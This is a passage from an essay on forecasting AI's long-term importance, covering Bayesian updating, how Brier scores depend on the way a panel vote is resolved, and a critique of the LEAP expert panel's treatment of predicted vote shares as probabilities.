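The presumption is most useful as a starting point that evidence can change. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, says how strong that evidence has to be:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Raising the probability from 1.2% to 35% requires the evidence from AI so far to be about 43 times as likely in a world where AI reaches level 9 by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. Starting from 14%, the evidence need only be about 3.3 times as likely. Rapid progress on many different kinds of task could plausibly be that strong. A ratio of 43 is much harder to reach, because investment booms and impressive demonstrations have also accompanied technologies that turned out to be less important. Someone who thinks the panel's 35% is far too high should therefore be ready to defend starting from the long record, or to explain why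 recent progress in AI is such weak evidence.

### Can anyone score a forecast of importance?

No measurement in 2040 will settle whether AI belongs at level 9. A later panel of experts could vote on it, but a vote would have its own problems. For example, a forecaster might give a 35% chance to level 9 or above, and 55% of the panel might then vote for it.

| How to treat the vote | Outcome | Brier score for a 35% forecast |
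| --- | --- | --- |
| The majority decides | 1 | 0.42 |
| The majority decides, after a small swing the other way | 0 | 0.12 |
| The share of votes is the outcome | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The same forecast looks poor, fairly good or excellent, depending on the scoring rule and on a few votes. Using the share of votes stops a few votes from changing the score sharply, but it rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's opinions. A forecaster who thinks AI will deserve only level 8, but expects 55% of the panel to choose level 9, should answer 55%.

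For its three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, LEAP first reported predicted shares of a later vote as if they were probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the mistake with an Icelandic volcano. If we ask what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, a sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, since nearly all of them will agree. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer about 100%, so we can't read their probability from their answer.

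An author of the LEAP report replied in the discussion that settling the question by a vote at least lets the organisers pay people for accuracy, and that averaging many such answers can be informative. That is a fair reason to use votes when there is nothing to measure. But the voters might disagree widely. In the same discussion, the critic thought that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, while the author said that some people believed AI had already reached it in 2025. If informed people disagree that much about existing systems, the result of a vote in 2040 could depend heavily on who is still on the panel.

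Even a unanimous vote would show very little about how accurate the forecasters are. A 35% forecast is compatible with either outcome, so it takes dozens of similar questions to show whether someone's probabilities are accurate. Tetlock and colleagues had 42 cases for nuclear weapons, but there is only one case of AI. Forecasts of narrower things, such as the share of working hours that people spend with AI or its effect on death rates, would be much easier to score. However, two people could agree on all of those numbers and still disagree about whether AI had mattered more than nuclear weapons.
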